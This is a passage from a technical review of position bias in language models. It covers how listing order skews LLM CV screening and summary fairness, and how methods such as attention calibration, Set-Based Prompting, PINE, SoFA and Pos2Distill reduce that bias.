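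They ran these tests on a version of ChatGLM3-6B that they had trained on recruitment data. In ordinary lists, it did best when the approved CV came first, but this advantage disappeared when the letters were shuffled, so most of it had come from the letter A. It also did best with D in fourth place and G in seventh, which suggests that it had learned to associate each letter with its usual place. A preference for the letter A can't explain Rozado's main result, because those CVs had names instead of letters.

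Du and Liu also trained a version called L3TR, with changes to its attention and position numbers. With shuffled letters, mean reciprocal rank differed by 0.014 between the best and worst places in L3TR, compared with 0.208 in the ordinary trained version.

Their correction for existing models needs no training. They measured the average probability that a model gave each letter over 100 practice lists, then divided each applicant's probability by the average for that letter. Suppose a model gives applicant A a probability of 0.30 and applicant C 0.24, and its averages for these letters are 0.15 and 0.08. The corrected scores are 2 and 3, so C moves ahead of A. The letters always ran in order from A to O, so each average combines the effects of the letter and its place in the list.

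A second method, pre-ranking, uses the bias. A program measures how similar each CV's words are to those of the job posting and puts the most similar CVs at the top, where the model is most likely to pick them. The table shows how often the approved CV ranked first, as a percentage.

| Model | Unchanged | With pre-ranking | With correction | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 7.9 | 22.8 | 8.6 | 25.2 |
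| GLM-4 | 68.2 | 70.0 | – | – |
| ChatGLM3-6B, ordinary training | 70.5 | 75.3 | 77.6 | 79.0 |
| L3TR | 79.5 | 79.7 | 80.3 | 81.0 |

The correction raised the ordinary trained model's score by 7.1 points but L3TR's by 0.7, since L3TR had little bias left to correct. The correction requires the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for closed models such as GLM-4. It also assumes that a given place in the prompt gives every applicant the same advantage. This may be wrong, since Yin and colleagues found that the favored place depends on the quality of the CVs.

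Pre-ranking raised untrained ChatGLM3-6B's score by 14.9 points, from 7.9 per cent. Random picks would be expected to score 6.7 per cent, so the model's original picks hardly separated good CVs from bad ones in these lists. The gain must therefore come mainly from the similarity measure, which moved the approved CV into a position that the model tended to pick.

### When sorting favors a group

Because of position bias, whatever determines the order of applicants also influences the model's choice, as pre-ranking shows. Similarity to the job posting is at least relevant to the job, but other systems may sort applicants by name, application date or a score from an earlier program. Du and Liu's test lists, for example, were sorted alphabetically by name by default.

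Suppose a model compares pairs of equally qualified applicants, one from group X and one from group Y, and picks the first in 63.5 per cent of pairs, as in Rozado's test. The list is alphabetical, and X's surname comes first in 80 per cent of the pairs. X then wins

0.8 × 63.5 + 0.2 × 36.5 = 58.1 per cent

of the time, although the model has no preference for either group. The table shows how the result depends on the sorting.

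| Pairs in which X comes first (%) | X wins (%) | Y wins (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 60 | 52.7 | 47.3 | 5.4 |
| 80 | 58.1 | 41.9 | 16.2 |
| 100 | 63.5 | 36.5 | 27.0 |

If p is the fraction of pairs in which the model picks the first applicant and f is the fraction in which X comes first, the gap is

(2p − 1)(2f − 1)

The gap is zero if either the model or the sorting is neutral. If the model favored second place instead, Y would gain. Deleting the names after sorting would not help, because the order would stay the same.

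Sorting by application date has the same effect if one group tends to hear about vacancies later. Sorting by an earlier score is harder to judge, because the score may contain real information about the applicants. But if the score underrates a group, both the score and their place in the list put its members at a disadvantage.

A model that breaks ties by position can harm applicants if sorting regularly puts the same people second. Someone with a surname late in the alphabet could lose ties at every employer that uses the same model and sorts by name. Yin and colleagues consider this kind of tie-breaking relatively harmless, which is true for the employer, who gets an equally good candidate either way.

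### Posts by different groups in one summary

Order can also affect how well a summary represents different groups. Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, used 25 sets of 90 tweets, each set on a single topic. Each set had 30 tweets in African-American English, 30 in what the researchers call Hispanic-aligned language and 30 in White-aligned language. Seven models summarized each set in five sentences, with the tweets either shuffled or grouped by dialect.

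To measure representation, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the summary and each group's tweets. The fairness gap is the highest of the three similarities minus the lowest.

| Model | White-aligned first | African-American first | Hispanic-aligned first | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| PRIMERA | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
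| Claude 3 Opus | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average of all seven | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

On average, the summaries best represented the group whose tweets came first. The similarity between BART's summaries and the White-aligned tweets was 0.64 when those tweets came first and 0.41 to 0.44 in the other arrangements. Standard measures of summary quality hardly changed with the order, so a developer who checked only those measures would have missed the effect.

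The order of the tweets had almost no effect on Claude 3 Opus. Its summaries were closest to the White-aligned tweets and furthest from the African-American English ones in every arrangement, including the shuffled one. Shuffling can't correct this difference because position doesn't cause it.

When the tweets were shuffled, Olabisi and Agrawal found no clear advantage for early ones in the other models, so shuffling did more than spread that advantage among the groups. They suggest that the models favor early text only when it is in a similar style. That is possible, but 25 topics is a small sample. Similarity is also an imperfect measure of fairness, because a summary can share many words with a group's tweets and still misrepresent its opinions.

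### Random order

Shuffling the CVs removes the average advantage that sorting gives to a group. In the example with groups X and Y, each group would win half of the pairs. The program has to shuffle again for every comparison, because reusing one shuffled list for many jobs would put the same applicants first each time.

Individual decisions still depend on chance. If a model picks the first applicant in 63.5 per cent of pairs and always gives the same answer to the same prompt, reversing the order would change the winner in at least 27 per cent of pairs (63.5 − 36.5). Choosing by lottery may be acceptable when the applicants are equally good, but a better applicant can also lose because of the random order, and the employer then has no job-related reason to give for the rejection.

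Running each comparison in both orders, as is done with AI judges, identifies the affected pairs but not which applicant should win. Yin and colleagues propose repeating each comparison at a higher temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random. In their example, the model scores applicant a at 5 and applicant b at 5.1, and adds 0.2 for being listed first. At temperature 0, it always picks the first applicant. If a higher temperature adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first applicant's score, a wins 62.5 per cent of the time when listed first, and b wins 87.5 per cent of the time when listed first.

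Yin and colleagues' method depends on averaging, although they say averaging can't reliably correct position bias. Averaged over both orders, b wins 62.5 per cent of the time, which correctly identifies b as the better applicant. If a always came first, a would win 62.5 per cent of the time, however often the program repeated the comparison. In the real tests, one CV was 1.5 times as likely to win as another of similar quality.

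### One applicant at a time

As with AI judges, scoring each CV in a separate prompt removes the effect of relative order. In Rozado's test, this also nearly removed the preference for women's names. When the models rated each CV from 1 to 10, those with women's names scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no individual model showed a significant difference.

When a model judges applicants separately, its judgments can be too coarse to tell them apart. Most of the models Chen and Xiao tested recommended every applicant for the shortlist. Roy and colleagues found that scores from 0 to 100 reflected added or missing qualifications better than yes-or-no decisions did. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, MiniMax-M3's average score for the CV fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still recommended it every time.

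The same score can also mean different things in different models. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an employer who changes models would need a new threshold. Asking a model whether each qualification is present gives a recruiter something specific to check, but MiniMax-M3 detected 26 per cent of the missing required qualifications, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87 per cent.

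Irrelevant details can still affect a score. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same CV 85 points under the names Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy. After the researchers removed two qualifications from the CV, the model gave it 55 points under Nadar and 78 under Duraisamy. They found no overall difference between the two groups of surnames they compared, so this example is evidence that individual scores can be unstable rather than that the model is generally biased against one group.

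*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found a more systematic bias when eleven models wrote applications for the same candidates and nine models scored them. The study's bias measure is 0 for an evaluator with no preference among the writers and 30 for one that always ranks them in the same order. DeepSeek V3.2's bias was 10.7 when it saw only the application and 14.9 when it also saw the CV, though the CV reduced the bias of most evaluators. An applicant's score may therefore depend partly on which AI model helped write the application.

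Direct comparison helps some models, and scoring applicants separately also gives that up. In the test by Du and Liu, GLM-4 ranked the approved CV first in 68.2 per cent of lists when it saw all 15 CVs together and in 62.4 per cent when it assessed them one at a time. For untrained ChatGLM3-6B, the figures were 7.9 per cent together and 32.7 per cent one at a time. An employer could score everyone separately, then compare only the applicants with close scores, showing them in both orders. A recruiter could decide the cases where the winner changes with the order.

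## Three ways to remove the bias inside the model

Besides repeating the question or asking for longer reasoning, a developer who has the model's weights can change how the model handles position. Researchers have tried correcting the model's attention for position, removing information about the order of the passages, and retraining the model to answer equally well wherever the relevant passage appears. Each method also tests an explanation of the bias, since removing a cause should remove its effect.

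### Subtracting position from attention

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, began with 20-document prompts in which the passage containing the answer came tenth and Vicuna-7B answered incorrectly. The wrong answers often drew on the first document, even after the researchers shuffled the list. In 526 of 712 cases, the document with wording most similar to the model's answer was in the half of the list that received the most attention.

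Attention followed a U-shaped curve across the list even when the documents were in random order. It also depended on content, because a gold passage in tenth place drew more attention than other documents did there. Hsieh and colleagues therefore treat attention as a sum:

attention to a passage in place k = relevance of the passage + bias of place k + noise

If the attention a passage gets is the sum of one effect from the passage itself and another from its place in the prompt, a place that gets more attention than another with one passage should also get more with a different passage. This held in 83 per cent of comparisons on 100 questions. Likewise, a passage that gets more attention than another in one place should also get more elsewhere, and this held in 72 per cent. Chance would give about 50 per cent, so the sum is a useful but rough approximation.

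To estimate the bias, the researchers put the same dummy passage in each place. Its relevance never changes, so any difference in the attention it receives comes from the place. They then subtract the attention the dummy receives in each place from the attention the real passage receives there. This leaves the real passage's relevance, minus an amount that is the same for every passage.

The invented example below has three passages of equal length. The figures are average attention weights per token, in ten-thousandths.

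| | 1st place | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the real passage | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Attention to the dummy | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Attention after the correction | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

The second passage has the least attention but the largest difference, so it is probably the most relevant. The method divides each difference by a temperature, 0.5 in these units, and takes the exponential, which gives 1.49, 3.32 and 1.49. It then divides the original total of 6.8 among the passages in those proportions.

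The subtraction uncovers information about relevance that position bias obscures in the raw attention. When the gold passage was in the middle of 20 documents, ranking the documents by raw attention put it in the top three for 20.5 per cent of questions, compared with the 15 per cent that would be expected from random ranking. Ranking by corrected attention put it in the top three for 68.3 per cent.

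Hsieh and colleagues then changed the attention in the last 16 of the 32 layers of two models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Tulu-2-7B. They left the early layers unchanged because altering them could make the output unstable. They tested the models on the Google queries from the 2023 experiment and on SynthWiki, a set of questions about fictional people whose biographies GPT-4 wrote. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, with 20 documents.

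| Model and questions | Attention | Gold 1st | 10th | 20th | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Google queries | Unchanged | 71.9 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 24.6 |
| | Corrected | 66.4 | 56.2 | 51.8 | 14.7 |
| Tulu, Google queries | Unchanged | 56.9 | 35.3 | 46.6 | 21.6 |
| | Corrected | 57.2 | 43.1 | 61.5 | 18.4 |
| Vicuna, SynthWiki | Unchanged | 53.7 | 43.6 | 60.2 | 16.6 |
| | Corrected | 57.8 | 51.2 | 68.8 | 17.6 |
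| Tulu, SynthWiki | Unchanged | 80.4 | 60.3 | 95.8 | 35.5 |
| | Corrected | 82.2 | 75.2 | 96.1 | 21.0 |

The correction raised accuracy in the middle by 8 to 15 points, which is good evidence that attention contributes to the dip. It did much less to narrow the position gap, which stayed above 14 points in every case and grew slightly for Vicuna on SynthWiki.

Accuracy also rose in positions where the models already did well. Tulu gained 14.9 points on the Google queries when the gold passage came last. A correction that only removed bias would take attention away from favored positions, so some of the gain probably comes from something else. The exponentials concentrate attention on the passage that seems most relevant, which could help wherever that passage is. Applying the exponentials without the subtraction would separate the two effects.

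The correction can also be combined with reordering. When Hsieh and colleagues added it to a method that sorts the 20 documents by relevance, average accuracy rose by a further 0.3 to 4.5 points. However, the correction needs extra runs of the model, and the number of runs grows with the number of documents.

### Attention to the ends of a list

The U-shaped attention curve may depend on the model recognizing a list. Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Basin*, measured attention from the question to each document in ten models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. All ten attended most to documents near the start or end of the list. The curve disappeared when the researchers made the documents run together by removing punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]".

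Token positions alone can't explain this, because the documents were in the same order with and without the labels. The models seem to have learned where a list begins and ends. Calculations for untrained networks leave out this kind of learning. But text without punctuation or capitals is also unusual input, and it may have disturbed attention in other ways.

AttnRank, a method by Yi and colleagues, leaves the curve unchanged and reorders the documents to suit it. It measures a model's average attention to each position over about 400 sample prompts, then puts the documents that best match the question where attention is highest. It uses attention from the first layer, which gave the best results. With five retrieved documents, average accuracy over the ten models was as follows, in per cent.

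| Order of the documents | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.6 | 32.8 |
| Best match first | 42.6 | 32.9 |
| Best match last | 43.6 | 34.5 |
| AttnRank | 44.7 | 34.7 |

AttnRank gained about 2 points over a random order on both collections. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA, putting the best match last gained almost as much and didn't require measuring attention. Cuconasu and colleagues had found a similar small gain from reversing a retriever's ranking.

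### Is the position curve the whole problem?

*Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* tested in June 2026 whether a program can sort documents properly in one pass after correcting attention for position, as it should if position is what makes raw attention unreliable. An automated research system ran the experiments and wrote the paper. In attention sorting, the model begins an answer, and a program adds up the attention each document receives and moves the documents with the most attention to the end. The standard version repeats this five times.

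The new version sorts the documents once, after correcting for position. Most documents in a long prompt are irrelevant, so it estimates the position curve from the documents that receive little attention, then subtracts the curve from the attention scores or divides the scores by it. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 600 SynthWiki prompts of about 28,000 tokens.

| Model | No sorting | One sort | One corrected sort | Five sorts |
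|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-32K | 72.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| YaRN-Llama-2-7B | 35.8 | 47.2 | 55.8 | 70.7 |

In LLaMA-2-7B-32K, one ordinary sort already moved the gold document to an average position of 165 out of about 166, which left almost nothing to correct. In YaRN-Llama-2-7B, which has a strong recency bias, the correction closed only 37 per cent of the gap between one sort and five. Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers chose the settings on the same questions they used to measure the results.

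The correction may fail because position affects more than the average level of attention. If a distant document gets almost no attention whether or not it is relevant, subtracting the average for its position leaves little to rank it by. Sorting again moves the document closer, where the difference between relevant and irrelevant text may be larger. Hsieh and colleagues assume that relevance adds the same amount of attention in every position, so their sum doesn't account for this. The experiment tested only one way of estimating the curve, in two old models, so a better estimate might help more.

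A correction can also change a model's internal vectors. *One Bias After Another* (2026) did this in reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. It trained probes to detect the correct option's position from these models' vectors, then removed the part of the vectors that the probes detected. This reduced the bias in many cases but didn't eliminate it, and the effect varied by model.

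### Giving every option the same starting position

A transformer gets information about order only from the causal mask and the positional encoding. If swapping segments affects neither, it can't affect the output. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) uses this in a method called Set-Based Prompting, which guarantees that order has no effect. The user must mark the segments that form a set, such as the options in a multiple-choice question.

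Tokens in one marked segment can't attend to tokens in another, and all the segments start at the same position number. For example, if a question takes up positions 1 to 20 and three options have 5, 8 and 6 tokens, each option starts at position 21, and the text after them starts at 29, after the longest option. That text can attend to everything before it, but neither the mask nor the position numbers encode the order of the options.

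The researchers prove that reordering the segments doesn't change any token's attention output, because attention is a weighted sum and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The same holds in each later layer, so the model's next-token probabilities don't change either. The proof applies to any transformer, however it was trained, so it shows how order reaches the model but not whether structure or training causes the preference for some positions.

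The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested versions of GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral on multiple-choice questions. They put the options in quotation marks instead of labeling them with letters, since letters would bring back an order. On MMLU, they compared the method's accuracy with that of ordinary prompts in all 24 orders of the four options. The method did at least as well as the middle half of the orders for the Llama 2 models, but as badly as the worst order for Llama 3.

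They also changed the mask and the position numbers separately. Changing only the mask reduced the difference between an order and its reverse much more than changing only the position numbers, although the size of the effect varied by model. So in these questions, later options' ability to attend to earlier ones seems to matter more than their higher position numbers.

Set-Based Prompting needs slightly less computation than ordinary attention because the model skips the connections between segments. But those connections can be useful. When the researchers applied the method to ten documents, it worked best when they put the documents into a few groups and separated only the groups. The guarantee then no longer covers the order of documents within a group.

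Some of the loss in accuracy comes from the unfamiliar format. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained Llama-2-7B and its chat version on MMLU questions in the new format. Their loss function was

L = max(0, m − (p − n))

where p is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer, n is that of the most probable wrong answer, and m is the margin they want between the two. On CommonsenseQA, which was not part of the training, accuracy in the new format became higher than the share of questions that the untrained model had answered correctly in at least one of two ordinary orders. Ordinary training on the correct answer alone made accuracy worse. The training barely affected the base model's general ability to predict text, with perplexity rising from 12.66 to 12.76.

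### Passages that can attend to one another

A judge that compares two answers loses useful information if neither answer can attend to the other. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PINE, a method that lets every passage attend to every other. Within a passage, each word can still attend only to earlier words. This preserves word order, which carries meaning.

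PINE also has to give the passages positions that don't depend on their order in the prompt. To score how important one passage is to another, it adds up the attention weights between them, calculated without positional encoding, and divides by the length of the passage being attended to. For each passage, PINE then puts that passage last and the others before it, with the most important nearest. If B scores 0.3 and C scores 0.1 for passage A, the order for A is C, B, A. The order for B may be different, so a passage has no single position. PINE ranks the passages in the same way for the text that follows them.

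The proof goes layer by layer. The vectors that enter the first layer contain no information about the order of the passages. The importance scores therefore don't depend on that order, and neither do the new positions or the vectors that leave the layer. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the output. The proof works only if PINE replaces ordinary attention in every layer and every head.

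To test what causes the bias, Wang and colleagues also blocked attention between passages in Llama-3-8B while keeping RoPE. They compared the resulting accuracy curve with the ordinary one, and the difference suggested that the causal mask mostly favors early passages and RoPE mostly favors late ones. This agrees with the theory of Herasimchyk and colleagues.

The researchers tested PINE mainly with AI judges on RewardBench. The gains were largest on pairs of answers to reasoning problems. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, and the average column is the mean of the two columns before it.

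| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 62.1 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

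Wang and colleagues compare PINE with the shuffled prompts and report gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases. That comparison is doubtful, because shuffling puts the better answer first about half the time, so the shuffled score should be close to the average score of the two fixed orders. For Llama-3-70B, it was 5 points below that average and lower than the score in either order. Measured against the average, PINE gained 6.4 points with Qwen2.5-72B, 3.5 points with Llama-3-70B and almost nothing with Llama-3-8B, and it lost 6.9 points with Qwen1.5-72B.

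Letting the passages attend to one another helps. An earlier method, Parallel Context Windows, blocks attention between segments and gives them all the same positions, much like Set-Based Prompting. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 56.5 per cent on the same reasoning pairs, while PINE, which allows attention between passages, scored 73.4 per cent.

PINE helped less with questions about documents. It scored 1.2 points above Llama-3-70B's average across different positions of the gold passage with 10 documents, and 2.0 points below it with 20. It removes the worst case without raising the average. It also takes about twice as long as ordinary inference with two answers and eight times as long with 20 documents, though the researchers had not optimized their code.

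### Several images in one prompt

When a prompt contains several images, later images can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. To test whether this causes position bias, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*, asked models the same question about each of up to 20 images. Blocking attention between the images or allowing it in both directions made accuracy more even across positions. Both changes also lowered accuracy, probably because the models had not been trained with these attention patterns.

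Their method, SoFA, is a compromise that mixes the two masks:

mask = (1 − σ) × causal mask + σ × two-way mask

Attention between images is as usual when σ (sigma) is 0 and fully two-way when it is 1. SoFA applies the mixture in every second layer and leaves the position numbers unchanged, so it reduces the bias but may not remove it. The researchers choose σ for each task using 32 examples.

The researchers shuffled the images several times and compared the best and worst runs. On BLINK, a collection of visual puzzles, SoFA reduced the share of Idefics2-8B's predictions that differed between those runs from 41.6 to 12.4 per cent. SoFA also raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points on average across six collections and five open models.

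The best value of σ depended on whether the order of the images mattered. Average accuracy across the models was highest at 0.75 for pairs of photographs and at 0.25 for video frames, whose order shows the sequence of events. On video, fully two-way attention scored 34.2 per cent, slightly below the ordinary mask's 34.9. The differences are small, but they fit the expectation that removing order does more harm when order carries meaning.

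Cheng and colleagues keep the stronger guarantee for prompts that mix images and text, using shared positions and attention in both directions. When two options receive exactly the same score, the guarantee holds only if the program breaks the tie by their content rather than their order.

### Training on answers from the best place

A model that answers correctly when the gold passage comes first can be trained on its own outputs to do the same when the passage is elsewhere. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) call their version of this method Pos2Distill in *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*. It is a form of distillation, in which a student model is trained to match a teacher model's outputs.

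The teacher is the original model, which receives the gold passage first and writes an answer. The student starts as a copy of the teacher. It receives the same question and documents, but with the gold passage in a less favorable position, and predicts the teacher's answer token by token. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities for each token, the same measure Gupta and Gandelsman used to bring a model's predictions under two prompt orders closer together.

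The researchers chose this loss because wrong answers often resulted from an error at a single token. In one example, the model began a name with "M" instead of "W", and when they corrected that token, it completed the right answer. The loss compares the student with the teacher at every token, so it corrects the student most where its answer goes wrong.

To balance the training, the method gives more weight to positions where the student differs most from the teacher, and it adds an anchoring loss to preserve the student's performance when the gold passage is first. The teacher's parameters never change, so the student's target stays the same.

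The table shows percentage accuracy on Google queries with 20 documents.

| Model | Training | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Before | 72.5 | 62.3 | 60.7 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 11.8 |
| | After | 70.5 | 70.7 | 71.3 | 71.9 | 73.3 | 2.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Before | 73.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.9 | 16.7 |
| | After | 69.9 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 2.6 |

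Both gaps fell below 3 points, though performance dropped slightly in first place. Training left the causal mask, layers and positional encoding unchanged. This structure may explain why a preference arises so easily, but it evidently doesn't prevent a trained model from using all the places in this test almost equally well.

Training on only 250 examples raised Mistral-7B's average accuracy from 64.8 to 70.2 per cent. The effect also extended to longer prompts. After training on prompts with 20 documents, the model's gap on prompts with 50 documents was 3.0 points, down from 17.8.

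Accuracy depended on the choice of loss. Training Qwen1.5-7B only to reproduce the text of the teacher's answers lowered its average accuracy slightly, from 61.2 to 60.2 per cent. Matching the teacher's probabilities raised the average to 65.1 but lowered accuracy at the first position from 73.6 to 61.7. Adding the weighting and the anchoring loss reversed most of that drop and raised the average to 68.4.

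Larger models had less bias before training. With 30 documents, training reduced the gap from 8.1 to 3.4 points in Qwen2.5-14B and from 7.0 to 3.8 in Qwen2.5-32B.

For questions that require two documents, the researchers used a different teacher prompt, which placed both relevant documents next to each other at the end. The student learned to reproduce the teacher's written reasoning when the documents were arranged differently. On two-document questions from the MuSiQue collection, Qwen2.5-7B's gap between the best and worst arrangements fell from 11.6 to 4.8 points. The method is limited because a developer has to know which arrangement works best for a given task and model before using it as the teacher.

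### Access, cost and remaining bias

All these methods except AttnRank change the model's internal calculations or its weights, so a customer who can only send prompts to a closed model can't use them. AttnRank only reorders the input, but it needs the model's attention weights to find the best order.

| Method | What it changes | Cost | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Attention weights | Extra runs for each list of passages | Gaps of 15 to 21 points with 20 documents |
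| Set-Based Prompting | Mask and position numbers | Slightly less computation than usual | None between marked segments |
| PINE | Mask and position numbers | 2 to 8 times the running time | None between marked segments |
| SoFA | Mask between images | A small set of examples per task | Reduced, by an amount that varies |
| Pos2Distill | The model's parameters | Training once, no extra cost per answer | Gaps of about 3 to 4 points |

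For a developer whose model answers many questions of the same kind, distillation has the best balance of cost and accuracy in these results. PINE is better suited to tasks where identical treatment matters more than speed, such as comparing two job applicants, because it guarantees that swapping their order doesn't change the result. The guarantee covers only order, so a model that prefers certain names or writing styles will still prefer them.

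The methods also differ in their risk to tasks in which order carries meaning. Set-Based Prompting and PINE affect only the segments that the user marks, so the rest of the prompt keeps its order. But if the user marked a series of updates as a set, as with the changing meal preferences in the test by Guo and colleagues, their order would no longer show which one was current, and the text would need to include dates.

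Calibration could cause a milder version of the same problem. Hsieh and colleagues warn that a preference for the start or end may be useful in some tasks, in which case subtracting it would remove a helpful signal. Distillation carries a different risk because the new parameters apply to every prompt, including those in which the latest statement should override earlier ones. The results for Pos2Distill cover finding and combining facts, where the place of the evidence shouldn't matter. Testing the trained models on a series of updates would show whether they can still use order when it matters.

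### Use on models from 2026

Experiments with these methods used models from 2025 or earlier, most with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The largest were Qwen1.5-110B for PINE and Qwen2.5-32B for distillation. There appears to be no published test of PINE, Pos2Distill or calibration with a dummy passage on a model released in 2026. Newer work takes similar approaches. *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026) uses attention to calibrate the choice of one image among several, and *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) trains language models to be less sensitive to order.

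Strong recent models may have little to gain on questions about documents. In the English test by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.2 already had a smaller gap than the older models had after distillation. There is more room for improvement on multiple-choice questions in other languages and in cheaper AI judges.
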